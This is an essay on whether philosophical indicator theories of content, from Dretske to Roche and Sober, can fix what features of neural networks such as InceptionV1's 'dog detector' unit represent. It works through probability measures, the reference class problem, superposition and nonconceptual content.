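# Do indicator theories of content explain what features of neural networks represent?

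## Indication, representation and the features of a network

Indicator theories of content are views in the philosophy of mind about how an internal state of an animal or machine comes to represent something. On these views, a state gets its content from the condition it reliably accompanies, much as a thermometer reading indicates the temperature. Researchers who study the internals of artificial neural networks often reason the same way when they name the features they find.

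A well-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Each of the network's units, or artificial neurons, has a numerical activation for a given image. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one of these units as a dog head detector that works whichever way the head is turned. They had two main pieces of evidence. When they adjusted an image to increase the unit's activation, the result was plainly a dog, though with impossible geometry. Photographs that strongly activated the unit also supported this description. The connections between units fit it too. In earlier layers, some units are active for heads that face left and others for heads that face right. These two groups inhibit each other, and the dog head unit takes input from both.

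All this evidence is about when the unit is active and what activates it. Few people would object to the name "dog detector" if it were only shorthand for that. But the name also suggests that the unit represents dogs, in which case its activity can be wrong, for instance when a fox activates it. No collection of photographs can show by itself that this response is a mistake, since the fox is just one more picture that activates the unit. Something else has to make the response a mistake, and the main question for indicator theories is whether indication, the relation between a state and a condition that it reliably accompanies, can do so.

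### Meaning that cannot be false and meaning that can

*Meaning* (Grice 1957) distinguishes two relations that the word "means" can express, natural and non-natural meaning. Spots mean measles in the natural sense, so someone who says "those spots mean measles" cannot go on to say that the patient doesn't have measles. Smoke means fire in the same sense, and if there turns out to be no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense, so someone who says this can add that the bus isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake. Sentences also have non-natural meaning, because a false sentence still means what it does.

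The activity of the dog unit seems to have natural meaning, or something close to it, but that isn't enough for representation, because representations can be false. Suppose a fox at an odd angle activates the unit. The activity doesn't naturally mean "dog", since no dog is there, so there is no error. To say that the unit misrepresented the fox as a dog, we have to assume that its activity has non-natural meaning. We also have to explain why that meaning is "dog" and not "dog or fox", which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

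Philosophers also distinguish derived from underived meaning. The percent sign's meaning is derived because it depends on people agreeing to use the sign that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theories presuppose that the content of thoughts is underived, so a person can think about percentages without any social arrangement to give the thought its content.

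A thermometer has more than one kind of meaning. The height of its mercury depends on the temperature of the room, so the height has a natural meaning that nobody gave it. The manufacturer also printed a scale beside the tube, and people take the mark "72" to mean that the room is at 72°F. This reading has non-natural meaning, because it can be false if the scale slips, but it has that meaning only because people print and read scales. On the usual view, thoughts can also be false, but their content does not depend on a reader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the remaining combination, natural meaning that somebody has assigned, may have no instances.

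Not all content can be derived. If a sentence gets its meaning from a thought that speakers associate with it, something has to give that thought its meaning, and Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, observes that appealing to further thoughts only starts a regress. The same point applies to a network. The category names that InceptionV1 was trained on have derived content, and so does the label that a researcher writes next to a unit. If the unit represented dogs only because researchers read it that way, its content would also be derived, like that of the printed "72". An indicator theory is meant to explain content that the unit would have even if nobody had ever looked at it.

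### Where indicator theories came from

The usual starting point is Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation", which argued against the idea that representations work by resemblance. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) replaced causation with information, a notion he adapted from the mathematical theory of communication, which deals with how far a signal depends on the state of its source. Information in this sense does not need an interpreter. In an example from Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), fingerprints carry information about who handled the gun even if no detective ever comes. Both philosophers wanted to explain content without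 presupposing any. Grice's account of non-natural meaning did not attempt this, since it explained what an utterance means by the speaker's intentions, which already have content. An indicator theory may use only things like causes, laws and probabilities, so it should apply to machines as well as brains.

Grice doubted causal accounts from the start. C. L. Stevenson had proposed that a sign has meaning because it tends to produce certain attitudes in an audience and to result from such attitudes in a speaker. Grice replied that many people who see a man put on a tail coat will conclude that he is going to a dance, yet putting on the coat does not mean this in the way a sentence would. He was objecting to theories of language, but the objection also applies to causal theories of representation, since reliable connections are common and very few of them are cases of one thing representing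 another. Stampe and Dretske both recognised that some causes of a state are irrelevant to its content (a blow to the head might set off a thought of dogs), and they appealed to the state's function, what it is for, to exclude those causes.

### Units and directions

What could play the part of the mercury in a network? The obvious candidate is the single unit. A unit in a network like InceptionV1 takes the activations x₁, x₂, … xₙ of units in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

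a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights and the constant b. Suppose that a unit has a weight of 1 from an earlier "snout" unit, 0.5 from a "fur" unit and −2 from a "wheel" unit, and that b is −1. (These names are open to the same question as "dog detector".) If the snout unit is at 2, the fur unit at 1 and the wheel unit at 0, the activation is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. If the wheel unit is at 2 instead, the sum is −2.5, so the activation is 0.

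Single units are often poor candidates. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find nothing in common among the three. Researchers call such units polysemantic. One layer of the same network has a unit that responds fairly selectively to cars, but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs.

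This is one reason why researchers look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers across many units. To find its strength on a given input, we multiply each unit's activation by that unit's number in the pattern and add the results. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A single unit is the special case in which the pattern has a 1 for that unit and 0 for every other. Another reason to look for directions is that a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can respond to a direction's strength in a single step.

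A layer can also have more useful directions than units, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five quantities of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When all five quantities were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each quantity was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

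Rarity matters because two conditions present together can make the network register a third that is absent. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If only one of the five conditions is present, at strength 1, its own direction reads 1, its two neighbours read about 0.31 and the other two about −0.81. A unit in the next layer with a cutoff of, say, 0.35 will get the right answer. If two conditions whose directions are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, their patterns add up to the pattern that the condition between them would produce alone at a strength of 0.62. The direction for that absent condition reads 0.62, while the directions for the two present conditions read 0.19 each and fall below the cutoff. If each condition is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, any given pair occurs together in only one input in a hundred, which is rare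 enough for the network to work despite the error.

This matters for indicator theories because a direction in superposition accompanies its condition only when certain other conditions are absent. The theories differ on how closely the direction must accompany its condition. It is also not settled how common superposition is in practice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as still a hypothesis for large language models, and cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. They also list cases in which a network encodes something that no single direction captures, and regard the search for directions as a useful approximation. Much current work still relies on this approximation, including the sparse autoencoders that researchers train to find very large numbers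 of directions.

### What "feature" refers to

Researchers in the field call the things they look for "features", but the word is ambiguous. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from the two papers that did most to establish the term. Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network, but they also write of "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, though they sometimes use it for things inside the network too. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, a property that humans can understand, would exclude properties nobody understands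 yet, such as one a network could well discover in protein chemistry. They settled, without much conviction, on the third, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

Papers still use "feature" in both senses. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions and nodes in circuits, all of which are inside the network and can be intervened on. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the presence of some concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition places features inside the network, but it also makes the link with a concept part of what a feature is,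 so one could not identify a feature first and then ask whether and how it relates to a concept.

It is simpler to use "feature" only for the internal item, a unit or a direction, and "condition" for the state of the input or the world in which that item is active. Williams also recommends the distinction between vehicle and content, which philosophers use for representations of every kind. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that represents something, such as the lines on a map, and the content is what it represents, such as the course of a river. A network's vehicle for dogs might be one unit or a direction across five hundred, and there is a separate question about whether the content is dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Answering either question may leave the other unanswered.

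Williams describes a vehicle as whatever is responsible for "encoding, detecting or representing something", but it is disputed whether detecting something amounts to representing it. A feature in a network is therefore best thought of as a candidate vehicle. Its condition likewise need not be its content. The condition is whatever in fact goes with the feature's activity, including foxes, while the content is what would have to be the case for that activity to be correct. An indicator theory is a proposal for deriving the content from the condition.

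### Three questions about a dog detector

Whether the InceptionV1 unit represents anything at all depends on what counts as representation. Dretske thought that even a thermometer has a trace of what makes thoughts be about things, and that people differ from it in how they process and use the information they receive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, reserving the word "representation" for components whose function is to carry content and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A unit could be active for every dog and no fox and still fail that test if nothing later in the network used its activity.

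If the unit does represent something, it might represent dogs, dog heads, or a texture that goes with dogs in photographs. Olah and colleagues complain that researchers lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely correlates with the object. More photographs will help to separate some of these alternatives, but not two conditions that always occur together in the available pictures. Choosing between those requires a theory of content.

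A further question is whether the network needs a concept of a dog to represent one. Dretske thought that seeing does not require concepts. He wrote that he, his small daughter and his dog can all see the same daisy, although only he sees it as a daisy and his daughter sees it simply as a flower. For networks, the answer depends partly on what "concept" means. Barez and colleagues use the word for any distinct, reusable unit of information, and in that sense a network with a working dog feature might seem to have the concept already. Philosophers usually mean a general ability to think about dogs that combines freely with other such abilities, and a single active unit is little evidence of that.

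## How closely a feature must track a condition

Indicator theories must define "reliably". Philosophers have proposed definitions ranging from requiring certainty to requiring only some change in probability, and two definitions can give the same unit different contents.

### Dretske's standard of certainty

The strictest definition comes from Dretske's 1981 book. Let r be a signal, s the thing it is about, F a property that s may have, and k whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal carries the information that s is F if and only if

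P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where the bar means "given". The second clause is there because a signal adds nothing if the receiver was already certain. The role of k is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a unit is active for anything furry. For a receiver that already knows the picture shows either a dog or a car, the activity carries the information that it shows a dog. For any other receiver it doesn't. Dretske thought that one could trace such prior knowledge back to earlier signals until none was left, although Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), notes that nobody seems to have worked this out in detail.

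Dretske also required the connection to be lawful. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a state that depends on a thing being spherical does not thereby carry the information that the thing is plastic. Similarly, if every dog in a collection of photographs happens to wear a collar, a unit that responds to dogs would not carry information about collars, however closely its responses match the presence of collars in that collection.

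Dretske gave three reasons for insisting on certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a picture shows a dog (at 0.91) and that it was taken outdoors (at 0.91), but not that it shows a dog outdoors, because the probability of both together might be as low as 0.82. Second, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, which Dretske called the xerox principle. With links of 0.91, the probability can fall to about 0.83 after two steps and below 0.4 after ten, and ten layers is not many for a neural network. Third, he thought that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would separate information from knowledge. If you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red until you look, even though the probability is 0.94.

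Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), accepted the first two consequences but denied that they were objections. We generally trust a conclusion less when it depends on several uncertain premises, and copies of copies get worse, so a theory should expect information to decay. He also pointed out that scientific instruments fail Dretske's test. Physicists expect particle counters to give some false alarms and miss some particles, and it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. (Only the false alarms matter to Dretske's definition, since a counter that missed half the particles but never clicked without one would satisfy it.) The argument about the bag of balls is better, but it concerns knowledge. A theory of content has no obvious need for it, since something can represent a dog without amounting to knowledge that a dog is there.

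Almost no unit in a network would meet the standard. A single fox that activates the dog unit brings the probability below 1. So do the images that Olah and colleagues generated to activate it, since no dog was photographed to make them. Directions in superposition also fall short. In the pentagon example, with each condition present a tenth of the time, when the reading along a direction is above 0.35, that direction's own condition is present only about 92% of the time, even though the network has no noise. Even a perfect record would not establish certainty, because a unit that gives a false alarm in 1% of its activations still has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 activations without any.

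Dretske thought some conceivable failures could be ignored. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, but engineers treat the spring as fixed when they interpret the reading, and he called such fixed background facts channel conditions. A defender of the dog unit could treat intact hardware and ordinary photographs as channel conditions, which would exclude the generated images. Foxes are harder to exclude this way because they appear in ordinary photographs. Scarantino makes the same point about a doorbell. Even if the wiring is sound, children sometimes ring and run away, so the ring doesn't guarantee that there is a visitor. Excluding foxes merely because they are not dogs would assume the content that the theory is supposed to explain.

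Suppose a unit activates for dogs, but also for foxes and some sofas. The only conditions it indicates with certainty are those broad enough to cover everything that activates it, such as "dog, fox or sofa of that kind". A unit with that content could never be wrong. Dretske tried to make room for error by requiring certainty only while the system is learning. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) objects that learners also make many mistakes during learning, and describes the result as a dilemma. Strict indication can give a state definite content but cannot plausibly explain error, while weaker indication allows error but relates a state to many conditions at once.

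### Weaker measures and a worked example

Suppose we have 10,000 images, of which 500 show dogs, 100 show foxes and 9,400 show neither. We count a unit as firing when its activation is above a fixed cutoff. It fires on 450 of the dog images, 60 of the fox images and 94 of the others, 604 in all. Under an indicator theory, should the unit's content be "dog" or "dog or fox"?

The smallest change to Dretske's definition is to require a high probability of the condition given firing, P(F | fire), instead of a probability of 1. This probability is 450/604, or 0.745, for "dog" and 510/604, or 0.844, for "dog or fox". It can't be lower for the broader condition, because every dog is also a dog or a fox.

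We can also use the reverse probability, P(fire | F), which is how likely the unit is to fire given the condition. This is 450/500, or 0.90, for dogs and 510/600, or 0.85, for dogs and foxes together. The figure for the broader condition is a weighted average of those for dogs (0.90) and foxes (0.60), so it can't be higher than the larger of the two.

A third option is to check whether firing raises the probability of the condition, P(F | fire) > P(F), and by what factor. Firing raises the probability of a dog from 0.05 to 0.745, a factor of 14.9, and the probability of a dog or fox from 0.06 to 0.844, a factor of 14.1. By Bayes's theorem, this factor equals P(fire | F)/P(fire). Since P(fire) is the same for every condition, the factor always ranks conditions in the same order as the firing rate, P(fire | F).

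Finally, there is mutual information, which measures how much one learns on average about whether the condition holds by learning whether the unit fires:

I = Σ P(f, u) log₂ [P(f, u) / (P(f) P(u))]

Here f is whether the condition is present or absent, u is whether the unit fires or stays silent, and the sum runs over the four combinations. For "dog" the four terms are 0.175 (dog, firing), −0.016 (dog, silent), −0.029 (no dog, firing) and 0.062 (no dog, silent), which add up to 0.192 bits. The same sum for "dog or fox" is 0.216 bits.

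| Measure | "dog" | "dog or fox" | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the condition given firing | 0.745 | 0.844 | "dog or fox" |
| Probability of firing given the condition | 0.90 | 0.85 | "dog" |
| Factor by which firing raises the condition's probability | 14.9 | 14.1 | "dog" |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.192 | 0.216 | "dog or fox" |

So whether the unit is in error when a fox activates it depends on which measure we adopt, and the figures alone give us no reason to prefer one over another.

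Scarantino's own proposal is that a signal carries information about a condition whenever it raises or lowers the condition's probability, relative to some background data. Scarantino means this as an account of natural information, the kind that smoke carries about fire, and leaves open how to get from there to representation. That is sensible, since the unit's firing raises the probability of dogs, foxes and probably grass, and the unit presumably doesn't represent all of them. A signal can also double a condition's probability, from 0.01 to 0.02, and still leave the condition very unlikely. Nicholas Shea had earlier suggested a version that counts only increases and requires a common natural reason for the correlation.

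Scarantino reports that Brian Skyrms identified the informational content of a signal with a list of such changes, one for each possible state, each expressed as the logarithm of the factor. For our unit the list is 3.90 for dogs, 3.31 for foxes and −2.59 for neither. Scarantino adds which state each number belongs to and how probable each state ends up (0.745, 0.099 and 0.156). Together these describe the unit's behaviour more fully than any label does, but they can't count its response to a particular fox as a mistake, because they are equally true of the unit whether the input is a dog or a fox.

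Several other authors assign each state a single content, the condition with the strongest statistical link to it. Artiga and Sebastián set out the main versions in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. Robert Rupert's 1999 theory picks the condition that gives the state the highest probability of firing, and applies only to representations of natural kinds such as dogs or gold. In Usher's (2001) *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a state represents dogs only if dogs are more likely than anything else to produce it and it makes dogs more likely than any other internal state does. The second requirement is meant to stop a general mammal detector from representing dogs. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proposed that a neural state is about the causally related events with which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions.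 Eliasmith also makes content depend on how later parts of the brain decode the state.

Usher calls his measure mutual information, but his formula is the logarithm of the factor in the third row of the table, applied to a single event, not the average in the fourth row. The two disagree in the example, so readers who see the term "mutual information" have to check which measure a paper uses. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, uses the average. He considers the candidates that the system could use for the task in question, and takes a representation's content to be the one it shares the most mutual information with.

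Theories like Rupert's and Usher's give "dog" in our example, which is the answer most people would want, but the way they reach it causes problems in other cases. A state's firing rate for a disjunction can't be higher than its rate for the member it responds to most often, so the state can never have a disjunctive content if the rates for the members differ at all. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of two mixtures of light that look identical to us. If one is very slightly better at producing the colour response, the response represents only that one. Likewise, the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs would represent only the one it responded to most often. Usher's second condition has a similar problem with duplicates. If two parts of a system track the same object and one does so slightly better, the other doesn't represent the object, even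 though backups are useful in both engineered and evolved systems.

### Which inputs fix the probabilities

All these numbers depend on the set of images. Suppose the unit still fires on 90% of dogs, 60% of foxes and 1% of everything else, but we swap the numbers of dogs and foxes, giving 100 dogs and 500 foxes. The unit now fires on 90 dogs, 300 foxes and 94 other images. The probability that an image shows a dog when the unit fires drops from 0.745 to 0.19, and the probability that it shows a fox rises to 0.62. Mutual information is now 0.036 bits for "dog" and 0.100 for "fox". Someone choosing between those two labels by either measure would switch from "dog" to "fox", even though the network hasn't changed.

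If we instead take the original collection and remove the 9,400 images that show neither animal, every remaining image shows a dog or a fox. The mutual information between firing and "dog or fox" falls to zero, because that condition no longer varies. For "dog" it is 0.057 bits. Mutual information is therefore now higher for "dog", whereas in the full collection it was higher for "dog or fox".

The probability of firing given a dog seems safer because it doesn't depend on how common dogs are, but it does depend on which dogs are in the collection. Suppose the unit fires on 95% of close-ups and 70% of distant dogs. With 400 close-ups and 100 distant dogs, the overall rate is 0.90. With 100 close-ups and 400 distant dogs, it is 0.75. By this measure, "dog in close-up" also seems to be a better candidate for the unit's content than "dog".

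Artiga and Sebastián make the same complaint with a case from biology. Droneflies are harmless but look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose that each insect produces a certain brain state in a predator 60% of the time, and that 40% of the insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. When the state occurs, the insect is then more likely to be a dronefly than a bee. But if the state meant "dronefly", it would be hard to explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal. They also think it would be strange if killing some bees could change what an animal's mental state is about. Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result in a related case, where the state a female uses to choose mates correlates better with males of another species. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this would make the female's behaviour hard to explain.

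Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A probability such as P(dog | fire) is only defined relative to some class of cases, and the same unit belongs to many such classes. Ruth Millikan raised the problem as an objection to Shea, using the example of bacteria that carry tiny magnets and swim along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming north takes them down to water with less oxygen, which they need. The pull of the magnet raises the probability that there is less oxygen in that direction if we count northern waters, but not if we count southern ones, and nothing stops us from counting only an arbitrary star-shaped patch of sea.

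Millikan answered that the right class consists of the cases that the animal or its species actually samples. Scarantino thinks this concedes that information is relative to a receiver's background data, much as a tree is climbable for a squirrel but not for a cow. Once we fix the data, the information that the signal carries for that receiver is an objective matter. Heemskerk notices that the problem comes up twice, since we have to choose both the possible values of a condition and the conditions to compare with one another. Sensory limits help with the first choice. For the second, he uses the function of the larger system that the state belongs to, meaning what that system currently contributes to a capacity such as recognising faces.

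A network has one advantage over an animal here, because its training set is a definite list of examples that can be counted. If the training set is the right class, the dog unit's content depends on the mix of dogs and foxes in training, whatever pictures people show it afterwards. But one could also argue that the right class is the pictures the network processes in use, particularly if it has been used for years on very different material. Published labels are usually based on neither class. Researchers normally measure a unit's selectivity on whatever collection is available, and they do the same for the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a condition off a network's activations. Such a figure is good evidence about the unit's behaviour on that collection, but whether it is evidence about content depends on the choice of class, which the probabilities don't determine.

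### Roche and Sober's test

A better formula might still work. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested this systematically for what they call purely probabilistic causal theories. These theories may use only a list of a state's possible causes and the probabilities that connect those causes with the state.

They set two tests, both deliberately easy. The first is a version of the disjunction problem. Let X and Y be conditions that never hold together, such as "this is a dog" and "this is a fox". Suppose that each sometimes occurs along with the state, and that "X or Y" is neither certain nor impossible. A theory passes if at least one assignment of probabilities, realistic or not, gives the state the content X rather than Y or "X or Y".

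The second test concerns how far back in a causal chain a belief's content lies. A dog, which has its own causes, causes a pattern on the retina, which causes a belief. Each link raises the probability of the later ones and screens off the earlier ones. For example, once we know whether the retinal pattern is present, learning that there is a dog doesn't change the probability of the belief. A theory passes if at least one assignment of probabilities makes the content the dog, rather than the retinal pattern or the dog's causes.

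Roche and Sober began with eight theories, two of which turn out to be equivalent:

| The content is F if and only if | Disjunction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| P(F given the state) = 1 | fails | fails |
| P(the state given F) = 1 | passes | fails |
| the state raises the probability of F, or F raises that of the state (equivalent) | passes | fails |
| P(F given the state) is higher than for any rival | fails | passes |
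| P(the state given F) is higher than for any rival | passes | fails |
| the state adds more to the probability of F than to that of any rival | passes | fails |
| F adds more to the probability of the state than any rival does | passes | fails |

None of the theories passes both, and neither does any of the 240 possible combinations that join two or more of the seven distinct theories with "and" or with "or".

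If a state represents the condition that is most probable given that state, "dog or fox" will always rank above "dog". Choosing the condition that makes the state most probable will always favor the retinal pattern over the dog, because the dog makes the state likely only by making the retinal pattern likely. Usher's extra requirement, which compares internal states, doesn't help, since the first requirement already excludes the dog.

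Some of the passes depend on the probabilities used in the test. In the assignment that Roche and Sober use for the disjunction test, Y makes the state less likely, whereas foxes make our unit's firing ten times more likely. When both animals make firing more likely, firing raises the probability of each, and the increase for "dog or fox" is the sum of the two increases. Firing adds 0.695 to the probability of a dog and 0.784 to the probability of a dog or fox, so the theory in the sixth row favours the disjunction. Roche and Sober found one formula that passes both tests by comparing the squares of the probabilities before and after, but they don't recommend it. There is no reason to square the probabilities instead of cubing them, and the formula fails when both conditions make the state more likely.

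The distance test is even harder to pass for units in a network than for brains. The one theory that passes it does so on an assignment in which the state sometimes occurs without the immediate cause under consideration. But a unit in a network fires when, and only when, its weighted inputs add up to more than the cutoff, so firing and this condition each have a probability of 1 given the other. Their mutual information is 0.329 bits, the most that any condition could share with this unit. On every measure in the first table, this condition on the previous layer scores better than both "dog" and "dog or fox".

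We could exclude such conditions from the list of candidates. Eliasmith similarly rules out anything that an internal computation connects to the state. Artiga and Sebastián object that this excludes too much, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body, and also too little, since it leaves in things like the light on its way to the eye. They suggest that a state's function might pick out the distant object, but then content would depend much more on function than on statistics. Roche and Sober are more hopeful about purely probabilistic theories, and think the failure of early attempts is no reason to abandon the research programme. Their results still put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that a selectivity score is enough to establish what a unit represents.

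### Whether such a content can explain anything

A further objection comes from the philosophy of neuroscience, and it would apply even if one of these measures always gave the right content. Mechanistic explanations account for what a system does in terms of its parts and what those parts do. A conditional probability doesn't seem to be inside the system. It can't be somebody's degree of belief, because a neuron or a unit works the same way whatever an observer believes. If it is a frequency, it is a fact about thousands of other occasions. If it is a propensity, a physical set-up's tendency to produce certain results, the set-up has to include whatever supplies the dogs and foxes. Suppose our unit is processing a single picture while someone adds a thousand foxes to the collection. The probability of a dog given firing drops from 0.745 to 0.374, but no activation or weight changes. On this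 argument, a content that consists in such a probability can't be a local cause of what the network does next.

Dretske's explanation of how information can cause anything suggests a reply. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. The knocking makes you believe that your friend has arrived, and it also frightens away a fly. Dretske says that the information causes your belief, because the pattern of the knocks both carries the information and convinces you. The information doesn't cause the fly to leave, because any knocks about that loud would have had the same effect. Likewise, a unit's activation is a local fact that later units respond to. If the activation carries information about dogs and also drives the output "dog", then the information is a cause in Dretske's sense, even though the probability itself doesn't cause anything.

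As Buckner explains, Dretske later distinguished the cause that triggers a piece of behaviour from the causes that structured the system so that this trigger has this effect. The unit's firing triggers the output now. The correlation between its firing and dogs in the training pictures helps to explain why training gave the unit a strong connection to the output. The correlation is then itself a past cause, rather than a redescription of the local one. Only the correlation in the training set plays this role, so correlations in collections assembled later don't count.

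The objection also assumes that what we want to explain is inside the system. Heemskerk follows Shea's maxim that explanations which refer to a system's surroundings suit things that involve those surroundings. The weights and activations completely explain why a certain number appeared in the output layer. But a full explanation of why the network usually identifies dogs correctly must also include how its activations relate to dogs.

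## Whether detecting something requires a concept of it

Anyone explaining how a network identifies dogs has to use the concept of a dog, but that doesn't mean the network has the concept. An engineer can likewise explain a thermostat in terms of temperature without supposing that it can think about temperature. But representing dogs might require more than responding to them does. We use the word "dog" to state the content of a dog representation, and many philosophers have held that nothing can be in a state with that content without having the concept.

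### The conceptual constraint

For beliefs, this view is hard to deny. Suppose Ann believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe this as an arrangement of particles, but that would describe her belief badly, because she doesn't think of her car that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the general rule, the conceptual constraint, that we should specify the content of someone's belief or statement using only concepts the person has. Two ideas support this rule: the description should be faithful to how the person takes the world to be, and how people take the world to be depends on their concepts.

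Defenders of nonconceptual content accept the demand for faithfulness but deny that it always depends on concepts. Gareth Evans, who introduced the term in 1982, asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Someone can see that two red chips differ slightly and still have only the concept "red" for both. John McDowell replied that the person also has the concept "that shade". His critics answered that a concept has to be usable after the chip is gone, and that people can distinguish far more shades than they can remember.

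Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, adds an argument about learning. A child can learn the concept of a pyramid by looking at pyramids. The child's experience must give a good reason to apply the concept, so it has to represent the pyramid's shape. But if an experience with that content required the concept, only children who already had the concept could learn it this way.

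### Zero-crossings

These arguments are about the conscious experience of whole people, whereas a unit is one small part of a network. David Marr's theory of vision offers a closer comparison. Its early stages find edges in an image by arithmetic. At an edge, brightness changes quickly, and in the middle of the edge the rate of change stops rising and starts to fall. Suppose the brightness values along a row of the image are 10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30 and 30. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 8, 8, 2 and 0, and the differences between successive steps are 2, 6, 0, −6 and −2. These differences change from positive to negative where the brightness is 20, the middle of the edge. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing.

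On this theory, states in the visual system of almost everyone who can see represent zero-crossings, though very few people have the concept of a zero-crossing. People are unaware of these states, but most of the time they are also unaware of their belief that the earth goes round the sun, and they need the concepts of the earth and the sun to have that belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early visual states differ because they work independently of everything else the person believes, so their content doesn't depend on the person's concepts.

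Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller went further and proposed that a state has nonconceptual content if and only if it is isolated from the person's other knowledge in this way. An experiment by Hansen and colleagues (2006) suggests this is too strict. They asked people to adjust the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, because a banana that really was grey still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas had evidently affected what they saw. But someone who had never heard of bananas could experience the same yellow, so the content of the experience doesn't require the concept of a banana, even if the concept helped to cause it.

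Isolation would also be too easy a test for a network. In InceptionV1, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so later layers can't affect the dog unit while the network processes a picture. Every other unit is isolated in the same way, including those in the final layer, which produces the category names. If isolation were enough to make content nonconceptual, any content in the network would be nonconceptual just because of how its designers connected it.

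Marr's states can also be described as representing either zero-crossings, which are features of the pattern of light, or edges, which are where surfaces end. A response to a sharp shadow can be an error if the content is "edge", but it is correct if the content is "zero-crossing". Most adults have the concept of an edge, but that makes no difference here, since the same early states could occur in an infant who lacks it.

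### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

In 2000 Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that "nonconceptual" can describe either states or contents. A state is nonconceptual if something can be in it without having the concepts needed to specify its content, while a content is nonconceptual if it differs in kind from the contents of beliefs. Most of the familiar arguments, including the one about shades of red, seem to establish only the claim about states. A perception and a belief might both have the content that a chip is a certain shade of red, even if only the belief requires a concept of that shade. Some philosophers, such as Robert Stalnaker, take the content of any belief or perception to be the set of possible situations in which it would be correct. On that view no content is made of concepts, so the distinction between conceptual and nonconceptual applies only to states.

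Suppose InceptionV1 has no concept of a dog. If only the unit's state is nonconceptual, its activity could still have exactly the same content as a person's belief that there's a dog, and the label "dog" would be completely accurate. If the content is nonconceptual too, "dog" is at best a rough translation. In either case, the network's lack of the concept is no argument that the unit really represents only fur or a texture.

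José Luis Bermúdez has objected that neither claim can be true without the other. There must be some reason why beliefs require concepts and perceptions don't, and the obvious reason is that they have different kinds of content. One could reply that beliefs and perceptions play different roles in the mind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this restates the problem, since we would still need to know why one role requires concepts. For a unit, the reply seems good enough. We can list everything that activates the unit and everything it affects without mentioning any ability to think about dogs, which explains why the unit could be active in a network with no such ability.

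### What Dretske thought a concept adds

Dretske, an indicator theorist, held that a reliable detector need not have a concept of what it detects. In *Sensation and Perception*, a chapter of his book on information, Dretske (1981) distinguishes detecting something from having a concept of it by how a signal codes information. A signal carries a piece of information about something in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing, and in analog form if it does. (Engineers use these words differently, for discrete and continuous signals.) The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form, while a photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it can't show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and what shape the cup is.

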